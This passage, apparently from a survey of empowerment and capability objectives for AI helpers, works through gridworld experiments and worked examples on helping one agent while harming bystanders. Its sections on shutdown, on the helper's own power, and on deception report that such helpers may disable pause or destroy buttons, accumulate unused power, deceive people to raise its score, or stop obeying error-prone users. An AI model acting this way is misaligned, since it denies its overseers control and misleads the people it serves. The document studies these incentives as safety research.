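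A helper may still wedge a door if it has something else to do. Suppose the agent's room has nine cells, each of two doors leads to another nine, and the horizon is long enough to count them all. Wedging a door takes five steps, during which both doors are shut. With discrete choice and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Helper's plan | Cells the agent can reach | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
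| Hold one door open | 18 | 180 |
| Wedge one door, then hold the other | 9 for five steps, then 27 | 196 |
| Hold both doors open | 27 | 270 |

A helper that can operate only one switch at a time does best by wedging the first door open, which frees it to hold the second. In this example, freeing itself is the helper's only reason to make the agent independent. A stronger helper that can operate both switches at once has no reason to wedge either door, so the agent depends on it for both.

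The general formula for entropic choice discourages one form of dependence, because it measures the uncertainty that remains once the helper's actions are known. If the agent knocks half of the time, and the helper opens the door only when it hears a knock, the helper's action reveals whether the agent went through, so choice is 0. If the door stands open and the agent goes through half of the time, choice is 1 bit. The helper therefore scores higher by keeping the door open than by opening it on request, but it still has no reason to wedge the door open rather than hold it.

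ESR also counts a door that the helper holds, because it learns from games in which the helper is present. ESR can reward the helper for locking the door if the agent keeps changing its mind. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms by tossing a coin at every step. With an open door between the rooms and a discount factor of 0.9, later tosses soon cancel the effect of each action, and effective empowerment adds up to 0.07 bits. If the helper locks the door after the first toss, that toss decides where the agent stays, and the total is 1 bit.

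The theorem behind ESR assumes that every state remains reachable, which excludes this case, but the reward does not exclude it. A shorter look-ahead would remove the incentive. If the helper counted only the next state, an open door would earn it 1 bit at every step, or 10 bits in total, while locking the door would still earn 1 bit. But the reward would no longer reflect delayed consequences, such as a door about to lock by itself. Corridor blocking needed a longer look-ahead, so no single setting suits both problems.

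The weighted sum that Guckelsberger and colleagues gave their game companion goes further and rewards the helper for being needed. A helper at the switch controls whether the other agent sees an open or shut door, which is worth up to 1 bit of transfer empowerment, or 0.3 points with their weights. A wedged door adds no transfer empowerment because the helper can't change what the other agent sees.

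A longer horizon does not make independence more attractive to a helper that assumes it will always be there. The estimate by Yang and colleagues accounts for the helper's absence by accident, because every agent in the simulation moves at random, including the helper. If the helper has five equally likely actions, it stays on a switch for two steps in a row only one time in 25. The program would therefore count a door that the helper holds open with the switch as mostly shut, and a door that is wedged open as open. Their experiments do not test this because their boards have boxes instead of switches.

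Heitzig and Potham propose doing something similar on purpose. To reduce people's dependence on the helper, they would make it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or working to reduce people's power. They present this as an addition to their main objective, which measures how many goals people could attain.

Such an assumption works only if the helper is patient enough. Suppose the example has only one door, and the helper may break down at any step, after which it can never hold the door again. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of breakdown at each step, wedging the door earns 1,752 and holding it earns 1,719. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding earns more whatever the chance of breakdown, because the helper loses more reward during the five steps with the door shut than it gains later from having the door wedged. A helper that overestimates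 its chance of breaking down will also spend time preparing for its own absence when it could be helping.

Dependence also gives a helper a reason to resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which a person has more power while the helper is active than without it. For most settings, the helper disables a button that would destroy it. It leaves a pause button working unless the person is too likely to use either button or would lose too much power while the helper is off. That loss grows as the helper becomes more capable while the person's own abilities stay the same, so the strongest helpers have the most reason to disable the pause button too.

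A helper rewarded for choice has a similar incentive if its calculation includes the time after shutdown. Shutting it down while it is holding a single door open cuts the total from 180 to 90. If the door were already wedged open, shutting the helper down would not reduce the total.

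## Experiments that vary the helper's capability

Few experiments test what a helper does when it gains new powers. In the main one, Yang and colleagues gave helpers four different sets of powers and measured the effect on a bystander. Earlier tests of these objectives mostly involved one helper and one helped agent, but a robot in a home or hospital also works around bystanders. If it assists a nurse, widening the nurse's options may narrow those of patients and other staff.

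Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first described the finding in a conference abstract about caregiving, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. They also announced versions of empowerment that let a helper assist one person without harming another. Their full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, followed in November 2025 and added that protecting the bystander reduced the helped agent's reward. The current version has a fourth author, Zhang, and a new title, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

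The experiments changed along with the title. For the first version, the researchers designed four boards by hand, each with a bottleneck, and started the helped agent in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. They trained helpers on four objectives: an estimate of empowerment, the variance substitute from Du and colleagues, discrete choice and entropic choice. With every objective, the helper reduced the bystander's empowerment on all four boards. This showed that the harm can happen, but not how common it is. For the current version, the researchers generated boards at random, tested 100 layouts for each set of powers, and compared empowerment with goal inference.

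### Boards with three agents

The test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a helped agent, a bystander and a helper on a 5×5 board with walls and boxes. The helped agent and the bystander each earn reward for reaching their own goal cell, and neither can move the boxes. One agent's reward does not reduce the other's, so any conflict comes from the layout and the helper's actions.

The program builds each board in four steps:

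1. It scatters walls at random and picks a starting cell with few open neighbours for the helped agent.
2. It chooses a goal for each agent. The helped agent must be able to reach its goal if the boxes are ignored.
3. It puts boxes next to the helped agent to trap it.
4. It places any remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route, and it discards the board if the bystander can no longer reach its goal.

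The helped agent therefore starts trapped, while the bystander starts with a clear way to its goal. This leaves the helper room to improve the helped agent's position and to worsen the bystander's. The results apply to boards of this kind, and harm to the bystander might be less common where it also starts trapped.

In the first version, the helped agent and the bystander learned their policies by reinforcement learning before the helper's training began. In the current version, both are path planners, which calculate a short route to the goal around any obstacles. They can take a detour if a box blocks the usual route, but they never learn from what the helper does. A person might avoid a hallway where a robot once trapped them, or stop the robot, but these bystanders do neither.

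The helped agent's ability also stays the same, so the experiment cannot show whether the same helper would do more or less harm if that agent were less skilled.

The helper trains for 1.25 million steps, in 50-step episodes, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its empowerment reward uses the rough three-step estimate described earlier. A helper trained on this reward sees neither agent's goal.

The goal-inference helper receives the helped agent's goal and earns reward for helping that agent reach it. Because it doesn't have to infer the goal, it represents the best case for goal inference, and wrong guesses about the goal cannot explain any harm it does.

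### Measuring the bystander's loss

Whether a helper has harmed the bystander depends on what would have happened otherwise. Yang and colleagues compare each trained helper with one that acts at random. Let E_B(s) be the bystander's empowerment in state s, and let V_B(π) be the expected discounted total, Σ γᵗ E_B(sₜ), when the helper follows policy π. With ρ for the random policy, the helper disempowers the bystander if

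V_B(π) < V_B(ρ)

Under the definition, a helper can disempower a bystander without intending harm, including by failing to act. For example, the bystander counts as disempowered if the trained helper leaves it shut in when a random helper would have freed it by accident.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about trade-offs, in which the helper benefits the helped agent at the bystander's expense. Repeated trade-offs add up to a net loss for the bystander. A standard identity in reinforcement learning expresses how the steps add up:

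V_B(π) − V_B(ρ) = expected value of Σ γᵗ Δ_B(sₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the trained helper takes at step t. Δ_B(s, a) is the change in the bystander's total if the helper takes action a in state s and acts at random afterwards, compared with acting at random from state s onwards. If these changes add up to a loss, the bystander ends up worse off than with the random helper.

Suppose a box blocks the bystander's hallway. The bystander has 0 bits of empowerment while the box is there and 1 bit per step once it is gone. A random helper has a one-in-ten chance of clearing the hallway at each step, and the hallway then stays open. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bystander's expected discounted total is 4.74 bits. A trained helper that leaves the box in place for one step and then acts at random reduces this total by 0.47 bits. If the trained helper never moves the box, it causes this loss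 at every step, and the discounted losses add up to the full 4.74 bits.

The identity holds for any helper policy, whatever reward produced it, so a helper that knows the helped agent's goal can cause the same kind of loss. The experiments measure how often trade-offs arise on actual boards, which can't be derived from the identity.

### Harm at four levels of capability

The helper has one of four sets of powers:

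- **Push only.** The helper stands on the board and can push a box next to it. It cannot pull the box back, so some pushes are permanent.
- **Push and pull.** The helper still has to stand next to a box, but it can move the box in either direction.
- **Move any box.** The helper has no body and can slide any box into a neighbouring free cell from anywhere.
- **Move any box and freeze.** The helper can also stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time, down from four in the first version.

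The table gives the share of layouts on which the trained helper disempowered the bystander:

| Helper's powers | Empowerment | Goal inference | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | 43% | 49% | No |
| Push and pull | 56% | 61% | No |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% | Yes |
| Move any box and freeze | 27% | 96% | Yes |

Each figure comes from 100 layouts, so chance alone would often produce the gaps of five and six points in the first two rows. The gaps of 27 and 69 points in the last two rows are far too large to be due to chance. The two objectives therefore have similar rates of harm when the helper has to stand next to a box to move it, but empowerment harms the bystander on fewer layouts than goal inference does when the helper can act from anywhere.

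Harm did not always increase with the helper's capability. Under empowerment, the rate of harm rose from 43% to 56% when the helper could pull boxes, a change just short of statistical significance. The rate then dropped significantly, to 31%, when the helper could move any box, and hardly changed when the helper could also freeze the bystander. Under goal inference, the rates for the first three capability levels are too close to rank, and the only clear change is the jump to 96% with freezing.

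The drop under empowerment is hard to attribute to the new power alone, because the helper loses its body at the same level and can no longer block a hallway by standing in it. But losing the body should have protected the bystander under goal inference too, and there the rate barely changed. The upper limit on empowerment may also explain the drop, since it leaves a strong helper little to gain from moving more boxes once it has freed the helped agent. A helper rewarded for the other agent's arrivals may still have reason to clear a longer route. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

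The rates of harm also leave out the benefit to the helped agent. A helper that freed that agent on every board and one that freed it on none could have the same rate of harm. The first version reports both harm and benefit for its hand-built boards. On those boards, the helper that could only push raised the helped agent's empowerment less than the one that could also pull, but harmed the bystander about as much.

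The rates also do not reflect how much empowerment the bystander lost. Because the horizon is short, a box that blocks the bystander's route five cells away does not change the estimate until the bystander gets closer.

### When freezing pays

Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing the bystander makes it easier for the helped agent to reach its goal but does little to widen that agent's options. This would explain why the two objectives differ so much in the last row, but the rates alone do not confirm it.

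Under the rules of the boards, agents cannot walk through each other, so a moving bystander may enter a narrow passage just as the helped agent needs it. A helper that knows where the helped agent is going can gain by stopping the bystander before it gets in the way. A helper rewarded for the helped agent's options gains less, because a bystander standing next to that agent blocks only one of its possible moves. Freezing the bystander there would also keep that cell occupied for longer.

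An empowerment reward can still favor freezing. On the hand-built board in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, a helper trained only on the helped agent's empowerment used the freeze action increasingly often during training. More freezing went with higher empowerment for the helped agent and lower empowerment for the bystander. The hypothesis can therefore explain why an empowerment reward favors freezing less often, but not a complete absence of the incentive.

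The choice of reference matters most at this level. A random helper picks from the same actions as the trained one, so it also freezes the bystander from time to time. If the helper had twelve actions and one of them was a three-step freeze, a random helper would keep the bystander frozen about 23% of the time. A trained helper that froze it 10% of the time, and otherwise left it alone, would look harmless by comparison. The 27% under empowerment may therefore understate the harm compared with having no helper at all. The 96% under goal inference is more striking because that helper did worse than one that already freezes the bystander at random.

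### Four ways the bystander loses out

The most direct loss for the bystander is being unable to enter its goal cell because something already occupies it. On one board in the first version, for example, the helper could slide a box onto the goal cell. A helper trained on the other agent's empowerment gets no information that the cell is anyone's goal, so it has no particular incentive to keep it clear.

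The bystander can also lose access to a bottleneck, a passage that only one agent can use at a time. On a hand-built board from the first version, the helper stands near the trapped agent and pushes a box to the right, into the hallway that the bystander needs. The helped agent's empowerment rises and the bystander's falls. The helped agent would have gained just as much if the helper had only stepped aside. A reward that covers only the helped agent is the same for both moves, so it gives the helper no incentive to choose the harmless one.

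To check whether the agents' goals caused the conflict, the researchers made 110 variations of this board, moving only the goals and the keys that the agents had to collect first. The helper disempowered the bystander on 106 of them, including boards where the two agents had different goals. On the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the helper could not push the box there. This suggests that the layout caused the conflict. But all 110 boards share the same hallway, so the experiment shows that the effect is reliable on that layout without showing how common it is on others.

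Sometimes the bystander loses because the helper leaves a trap in place. On the hallway board, the helper can pull as well as push, so it could free the helped agent and then reopen the hallway. It never does, because reopening the hallway doesn't increase its reward. The ability to reverse a harmful action protects the bystander only if the helper has a reason to use it.

Freezing differs from the other three losses because the helper acts on the bystander directly. Those losses can be side effects of where boxes and agents end up, but the freeze action only serves to stop the bystander. On the hand-built board, the helper learned to freeze the bystander because doing so raised the helped agent's empowerment, although the programmers never rewarded the helper for harming anyone.

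### Rewarding the helper for both agents

An obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues trained a helper on the sum

E_helped + E_bystander

A helper that maximised joint empowerment, a sum that includes the bystander's empowerment, was tested on the 106 boards where the original helper had disempowered the bystander. The companion in the dungeon game also maximised a sum of empowerments, but its extra terms were for its own empowerment and its influence on the player, not for a third agent.

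The researchers expected the sum to be only a partial fix, but it protected the bystander better than they predicted. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose on 52% of the boards and did not change significantly on the other 48%. Across all 106 boards, the bystander earned significantly more reward than under the original objective, and the helped agent earned significantly less.

The split between the boards is less certain than the overall result. An appendix to the first version counts 51 boards where the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 where it was still disempowered, which reverses the two percentages. The appendix sorts boards by whether the bystander's empowerment rose or fell between the first and last five rounds of training, so even a tiny fall counts as disempowerment. On average, the bystander's final empowerment was 2.08% higher than with a random helper in one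 group and 0.59% lower in the other, where the difference is indistinguishable from zero. The sum therefore mostly prevented a loss of empowerment and added little.

When the two agents' interests conflict, it follows from the formula that a helper trained on the sum of their empowerment can leave the helped agent worse off than the original helper would. Suppose the only way to free the helped agent is to push a box into the bystander's hallway, which gives the helped agent 1 bit and takes 1.58 bits from the bystander. The original helper pushes the box, but the helper trained on the sum does not, so the helped agent stays trapped. If the bystander would lose only 0.32 bits, the second helper pushes the box too, so training on the sum can still disempower the bystander.

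Some losses on these boards, however, are not necessary trade-offs. On the original hallway board, the helper could have freed the helped agent by stepping aside, without harming the bystander. Yet the helper trained on the sum left the helped agent with significantly less empowerment and reward than the original helper did. This may be because a free bystander competes for the narrow passage, or because the helper did not learn the best policy for its new reward. The helped agent and the bystander both still did better on that board than with a random helper.

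Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but van der Heiden and colleagues defined it differently. They treated all the agents as a single unit and measured the maximum information that the agents' combined actions could carry about the next state. They added this quantity to a shared task reward to train teams whose members respond to one another. Every agent in their experiments belonged to the team, so there was no bystander.

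The two definitions agree when the agents cannot affect each other and differ when they compete for space. Suppose a single free cell lies between two agents, and each can either enter it or stay put. If both try to enter, neither succeeds. Each agent has 1 bit of empowerment if we assume the other stands still, so the sum is 2 bits. Together they can produce only three outcomes, with the first agent in the cell, the second in it, or neither, so the combined measure is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The sum is larger because it counts the contested cell twice. Yang and colleagues' estimate reduces this double counting by having the other agents move at random, but it still scores each agent separately.

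The combined measure has a different weakness as a safeguard for bystanders. If the agents' actions do not interfere, it gives 4 bits both to two agents with four options each and to a pair in which one agent has sixteen options and the other cannot move. The sum of individual empowerments is also 4 bits in both cases, so neither measure gives the helper a reason to prefer the more equal outcome.

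Adding bystanders makes the sum harder to use. The helper needs to know what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic. The helped agent's share of the reward also shrinks as the group grows. With ten bystanders, a move that takes 0.11 bits from each of them outweighs a gain of 1 bit for the helped agent. In the current version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggest that a helper that accepts less reward for its user in order to protect others may fit society's values better, but they leave open whose interests should count. Heitzig and Potham reject equal weights and give more weight to people with the least power.

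## Objectives that allow for limited ability and unequal power

Unequal weights are one part of a larger change that Heitzig and Potham propose. They argue that empowerment in the 2005 sense has no clear meaning in terms of goals and does not account for people's mistakes. Their 2026 objective instead measures how many goals a person could attain. The idea comes from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who judged people's welfare by what they are able to do. The helper needs a model of the world, a list of each person's possible goals, and a prediction of how that person would behave with each goal. It does not know or estimate what anyone wants.

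### From possible goals to one person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as every state in which a door is open. For each goal g, the helper calculates the person's capability C, which is the chance that they will attain the goal from the current state s, with later success counting for less:

C_g(s) = 1 if s belongs to g, and otherwise γ · (expected value of C_g in the next state)

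Here γ is the person's discount factor. If the world reaches a final state outside g, C_g is 0. The expected value depends on the helper's policy and its predictions of the person's behavior, including habits and mistakes. C is therefore low for a goal that a perfect agent would reach but this person would often miss.

The person's power, in bits, is the logarithm of a sum over all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

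Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, reduces the weight of unreliable goals. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, gives four goals with a capability of 0.5 each. The sum of their squares is 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

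Because C measures success, this objective avoids a weakness of information measures. In the earlier example with swapped controls, the capability for each goal would fall from 0.9 to 0.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from axioms. Under one axiom, unreachable goals add nothing, and under another, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. A third requires that delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations ranks higher. The logarithm follows from requiring power to add up across unrelated situations. The axioms do not determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because of a symmetry. With that value, a person whose k outcomes are all left to chance has −log₂ k bits, and a person in full control has log₂ k bits. They call the simple discounting in C a pragmatic choice, since their axioms allow other forms.

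### Fewer options for a weaker agent

Suppose the helper can give a person any number of buttons, each of which delivers a different goal. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the chance of pressing the right one among k buttons is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β again measures how reliably the person picks good actions. With two buttons, a person with β = 2 presses the wrong one 12% of the time, and a person with β = 5 does so 0.7% of the time. The table shows what happens as the buttons multiply, with ζ = 2 and no discounting:

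| Buttons | Empowerment, 2005 sense (bits) | β = 2: right button | β = 2: power (bits) | β = 5: right button | β = 5: power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.63 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 60% | 1.09 | 97% | 2.49 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 28% | 0.65 | 89% | 3.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 7% | −1.05 | 60% | 5.17 |

Empowerment as defined in 2005 keeps rising for both people as buttons are added, but by the new measure the weaker person is worse off with a hundred buttons than with two. Power falls below zero in this example because only the buttons' outcomes count as goals. In the full objective, power is never negative because every state belongs to some goal, including the state the person is already in.

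Heitzig and Potham prove that the best number of buttons is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 6 for the weaker person and 147 for the stronger. They conclude that their helper would avoid overwhelming people, but these menus are still long. With six buttons the weaker person presses the wrong one 40% of the time, and with 147 the stronger person does so half the time. For fairly reliable people, the share of correct presses at the best menu size is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ. A programmer who wanted people to get the right result 90% of the time would have to set ζ to about 10.

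### When the measure is an upper bound on empowerment

Heitzig and Potham compare power with empowerment for a single choice in which every possible outcome counts as a goal. If the person is fully rational and ζ = 1, their power is at least as high as their empowerment. For example, an agent that steps left or right and slips the wrong way one time in ten has 0.53 bits of empowerment and log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of power. The axioms rule out ζ = 1, so this case is only a comparison. For ζ > 1, power is at least as high as empowerment minus (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. For sequences of choices, they only conjecture that similar relations hold.

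The relation no longer holds when the person makes mistakes. If two buttons always work but the person presses the right one only 60% of the time, empowerment is still 1 bit, because it depends only on the buttons. But power at ζ = 1 is log₂(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.26 bits.

### Weighing one person against another

Yang and colleagues found that helping one agent can reduce another's empowerment, so the objective also needs a way to compare people. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into one number:

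P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the objective favours those with little power, and the axioms allow any value above zero. The simplest choice is ξ = 1, the value in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the objective. Each person then adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals, so a person with 4 bits adds 1/16 and a person with 1 bit adds 1/2. Suppose the helper can give one more bit to either of them:

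| Who gets the extra bit | Stronger person | Weaker person | Sum | P | Gain in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.563 | 0.83 | – |
| The weaker person | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.313 | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| The stronger person | 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.531 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The extra bit is worth about ten times as much if it goes to the weaker person. With equal weights, the total would rise by 1 bit either way.

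The two objectives can also disagree about whether to help at all. Suppose that freeing a trapped agent would take it from one option to two, a gain of 1 bit, but cut a bystander from twelve options to four, a loss of 1.58 bits. A helper that weights both changes equally would leave the agent trapped. With ξ = 1, the sum falls from 1 + 1/12 to 1/2 + 1/4, so P rises and a helper that maximizes P would free the agent. If the same help cut the bystander from three options to one, also a loss of 1.58 bits, the sum would rise from 1 + 1/3 to 1/2 + 1 and this helper would do nothing.

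Heitzig and Potham also want to protect a person's last choice between two options. They prove that no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking that choice away, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this guarantee holds against gains to only one other person. If two others each rose from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, P would increase even though the first person had lost their last choice. Protecting one person against gains to a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10, and the helper would then attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

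A preference for equal power can still produce an unequal split of resources. In one example from 2025, a person's power is the square of their share of a resource, so an equal split between two people gives each of them 0.25 bits, while giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit. With ξ = 1, the helper gives everything to one person.

The formula also depends on a fixed list of people, because each person on it lowers P. If the weaker person in the table died and the program dropped them from the list, P would rise from 0.83 to 4. The program therefore has to keep dead people on the list and count them as having no power. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case, though they expect questions about population ethics and who counts as human to arise when the method covers very large groups.

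### Power over time, and a soft choice of action

The helper adds up the shortage of power over all future steps:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_rᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here t counts the steps from now, γ_r is the helper's discount factor and E is the average over possible futures. A positive η makes the helper prefer steady power to alternating highs and lows. For one person, with η, ρ and ξ all set to 1 and no discounting, 2 bits at each of two steps give a shortage of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, while 1 bit followed by 3 gives a larger shortage of 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. The axioms also permit a version that is indifferent to ups and downs, but Heitzig and Potham chose the one that prefers steady power because they want the helper to even them out. A higher ρ makes the helper more averse to uncertainty, and ρ = 1 lets it calculate L one step at a time.

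Each further step adds to the shortage, so a future that ends early can score better than one that continues. If power stays at 1 bit, the shortage adds up to 1.5 over three steps and 5 over ten. A helper that could end an episode would have a reason to do so, unless the program treated the end as a lasting state without power. Heitzig and Potham model the helper's destruction this way, but they do not require the same for every ending.

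The last step turns L into behaviour. The helper chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action. With β_r = 5, an action that is 1 bit better is 32 times as likely. If there were no later steps to consider, the helper would give the extra bit to the weaker of the two people in the table about 93% of the time. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft choice to strict maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a helper that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice them. The drawback is that the helper sometimes takes an action it rates as worse.

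### Orders, corrections and the off switch

Besides the result on menus, Heitzig and Potham prove three results about how such a helper would behave, each in a small invented situation.

In one example, a person who gives the wrong command 10% of the time orders the helper to do A or B. The helper decides in advance how often to ask for confirmation. It asks once if the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the helper considers only present power. One confirmation reduces the chance of doing the wrong task from 10% to about 1%, and the delay from a second would outweigh its benefit. The 2025 version of the example gave two confirmations because it left out the delay of the final, successful round. The helper eventually obeys, since otherwise the person could not attain the goal at all. Heitzig and Potham argue that a helper that maximised empowerment in the 2005 sense would ignore mistakes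 and have no reason to ask.

A helper that can commit to a plan does at least as well by announcing it as by keeping it secret. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person and a helper that always takes the best action. An example from 2025 has two buttons and two tasks. If the helper labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a rational person gets whichever task they want and has 1 bit of power. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess. With ζ = 2, responding to these guesses gives −1 bit, while doing task A whatever the person presses gives 0 bits.

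The same calculation is less favourable to a weak agent. If the person presses the wrong labelled button with probability ε, the sum is 2(1 − ε)². When ε exceeds about 29%, this falls below 1, and the helper scores higher by doing task A regardless of what the person wants. The preference for reliability discourages the helper from offering options that a person would use badly, but it can also lead the helper to stop following instructions from someone who makes many mistakes. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the helper makes the commitment only if it considers the person rational enough to use it.

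The third result covers the pause and destroy buttons from the earlier discussion of shutdown. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the helper's assistance, ξ and η are 1, and the helper's discount factor is 0.99. Working through the formulas in the proof gives the following limits:

| Goals the person can attain alone | Leaving only the pause button on beats disabling both if the person wants a pause less often than |
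|---|---|
| 90 | 9% of the time |
| 50 | 1% of the time |
| 10 | 0.1% of the time |

When a person depends on the helper for most of what they can do, they keep the pause button only if they hardly ever use it.

### Predictions without proof

Heitzig and Potham describe several other behaviours without a formal proof. They expect the helper to hesitate before making irreversible changes, because waiting preserves the person's chance to reverse the decision. They also expect it to follow social norms, since people who rely on a norm would lose power if the helper broke it.

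The helper would withhold dangerous things from people who might misuse them. In the 2025 version of this argument, a person with 100 attainable goals asks for a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the choice adds slightly to the person's power, but a coma would remove nearly all of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the helper provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. This limit falls with the square of the number of attainable goals, so a person with ten times as many goals has to be a hundred times less likely to take the pill. A more capable helper that gives people more options would therefore let them take fewer risks.

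The objective puts no limit on the helper's own power. Heitzig and Potham predict that the helper would protect its own existence and might become more powerful than the people it serves. In their 2025 example, the helper opens a series of boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The helper hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing those over would take time and give nobody more power. It leaves the ones it keeps unused unless it needs them to reach the next box. The later paper calls it debatable whether the helper's growing power is a problem if people's power grows too.

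Deception can also raise the score. Suppose two people, each with a single goal, choose whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other does not, and their chances of success are 1/3 and 1. If the helper convinces each that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P rises from −3.3 to −1.8, so the helper prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's total power. As a possible remedy, they suggest penalising the difference between people's beliefs about others and the helper's own predictions.

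### The key and the door

The 2025 paper includes the only experiment with this family of objectives, in a small gridworld. One person stands behind a locked door they cannot open, and their goal is a cell on the other side. The helper does not know the goal and treats every open cell as a possible goal. It can fetch a key and unlock the door.

In the first of two training phases, the program learns how the person would behave for each possible goal if they expected the helper to take the worst action it has not ruled out. In the second, this behaviour stays fixed while the helper learns to increase the person's power. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, β_r = 5 and discount factors of 0.99. In all five training runs, the helper collected the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

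This shows that the objective can produce useful help on one small board. The experiment included only one person, so it could not test whether the objective protects weaker people. It also did not vary the person's ability, and the simulated person behaved as the helper's model predicted, so the effect of a wrong model remains unknown. The experiment did not compare the objective with any other, and a helper rewarded for the number of cells the person can reach might well have learned the same behaviour.

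Calculating the measure exactly is impractical in large worlds, because the helper has to predict the person's success at every goal. The 2026 paper has no experiments and leaves faster estimation and testing to a companion paper. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a related quantity, an agent's own empowerment, from the number of skills it can carry out from a given state. Agents that maximised this estimate learned to build a house in the survival game Crafter, but they had nobody to help.

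### When the helper misjudges the person

Every step of the objective depends on the model of how people behave. If that model is wrong, the helper can count options that a person is unable to use, as in the earlier example of the wheelchair user and the ladders. With several people, the same error can also change who gets help. Suppose the helper estimates that the weaker person in the table above has 5 bits when they have only 1. The weighting meant to protect the weakest person then directs the extra bit to the person with 4 bits, and true P rises by 0.08 when it could have risen by 0.85.

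A helper that underrated people would also offer them fewer options, ask for confirmation more often and, beyond the 29% limit in the two-button example, stop following their orders.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a helper unsure of someone's ability should average over a range of values of β. For instance, if people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β is roughly between 3 and 7. Averaging helps with uncertainty inside the range, but a very weak agent, such as the person with β = 2, would fall outside it. They also suggest estimating β from observation.

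Knowing β exactly may not be enough to predict how a person will behave. The 2025 paper gives the example of an agent that can stay where it earns reward or leave for a place where it earns none. At β ≈ 0.275, the equations have three solutions, in which the agent stays 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. An agent that expects to make mistakes later sees less value in staying, so it stays less often, which confirms its expectation. The 2026 paper takes the behaviour model as given and assumes that no state recurs. An ordinary gridworld, where an agent can step back to its previous cell, fits this assumption only if the state includes the time step.

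Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but wrong model of people. They ask for independent attempts to make the whole system fail and tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

### Which goals go on the list

The measure also depends on how finely the programmer divides the goals. Suppose a person cares only about dinner and a walk, but also has seven useless switches like those in the example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. If the list of goals contains only dinner and the walk, making both available gives 1 bit and the switches give nothing. If every combination of switch positions counts as a goal, the switches give up to 7 bits.

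Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poorly chosen or manipulated list of goals can distort the result. They suggest, among other options, treating every state in the world model as a goal. The programmer then no longer picks the goals but still decides how much detail the states contain, and if the states include the switches, the switches will count toward the result.

They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, instead of counting all goals equally, and updating the weights as the helper observes the person. Dinner and the walk would soon outweigh the switches. Depending on how quickly the weights change, the helper would behave more like one that widens options or more like one that serves an estimated goal. The more it served an estimated goal, the more its help would suffer from mistakes in inferring that goal.

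## Whether more options are what a dependent agent needs

Even a perfect measure of someone's options would not show whether that person needs more of them. This matters most for a dependent agent, such as a small child, a patient or a pet, because it relies on its helper and often cannot refuse the help.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good helper to a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions that matter without settling in advance how the child's life should turn out. Like the helper, the parent doesn't know what the child will eventually want. Suppose a child's favourite ambition has a 10% chance of changing each year. The chance that the child still has the same ambition after ten years is only about 35%. Training for that ambition alone would probably be wasted, while health, savings and the ability to read would be useful for most other ambitions.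 The argument for this kind of general help gets stronger the longer the help has to last.

Parents also comfort a child who is in pain and keep the child away from danger. A reward for options does not count the pain, and it counts the danger only if an accident would leave the child with fewer options.

### Empowerment as a goal for powerful AI

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, makes a much larger claim for options in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that an AI more capable than people would not need a detailed model of human values, because increasing people's empowerment would serve whatever values they have. He also thinks that building in today's values could be disastrous, because values drift over time and errors in a model of them compound.

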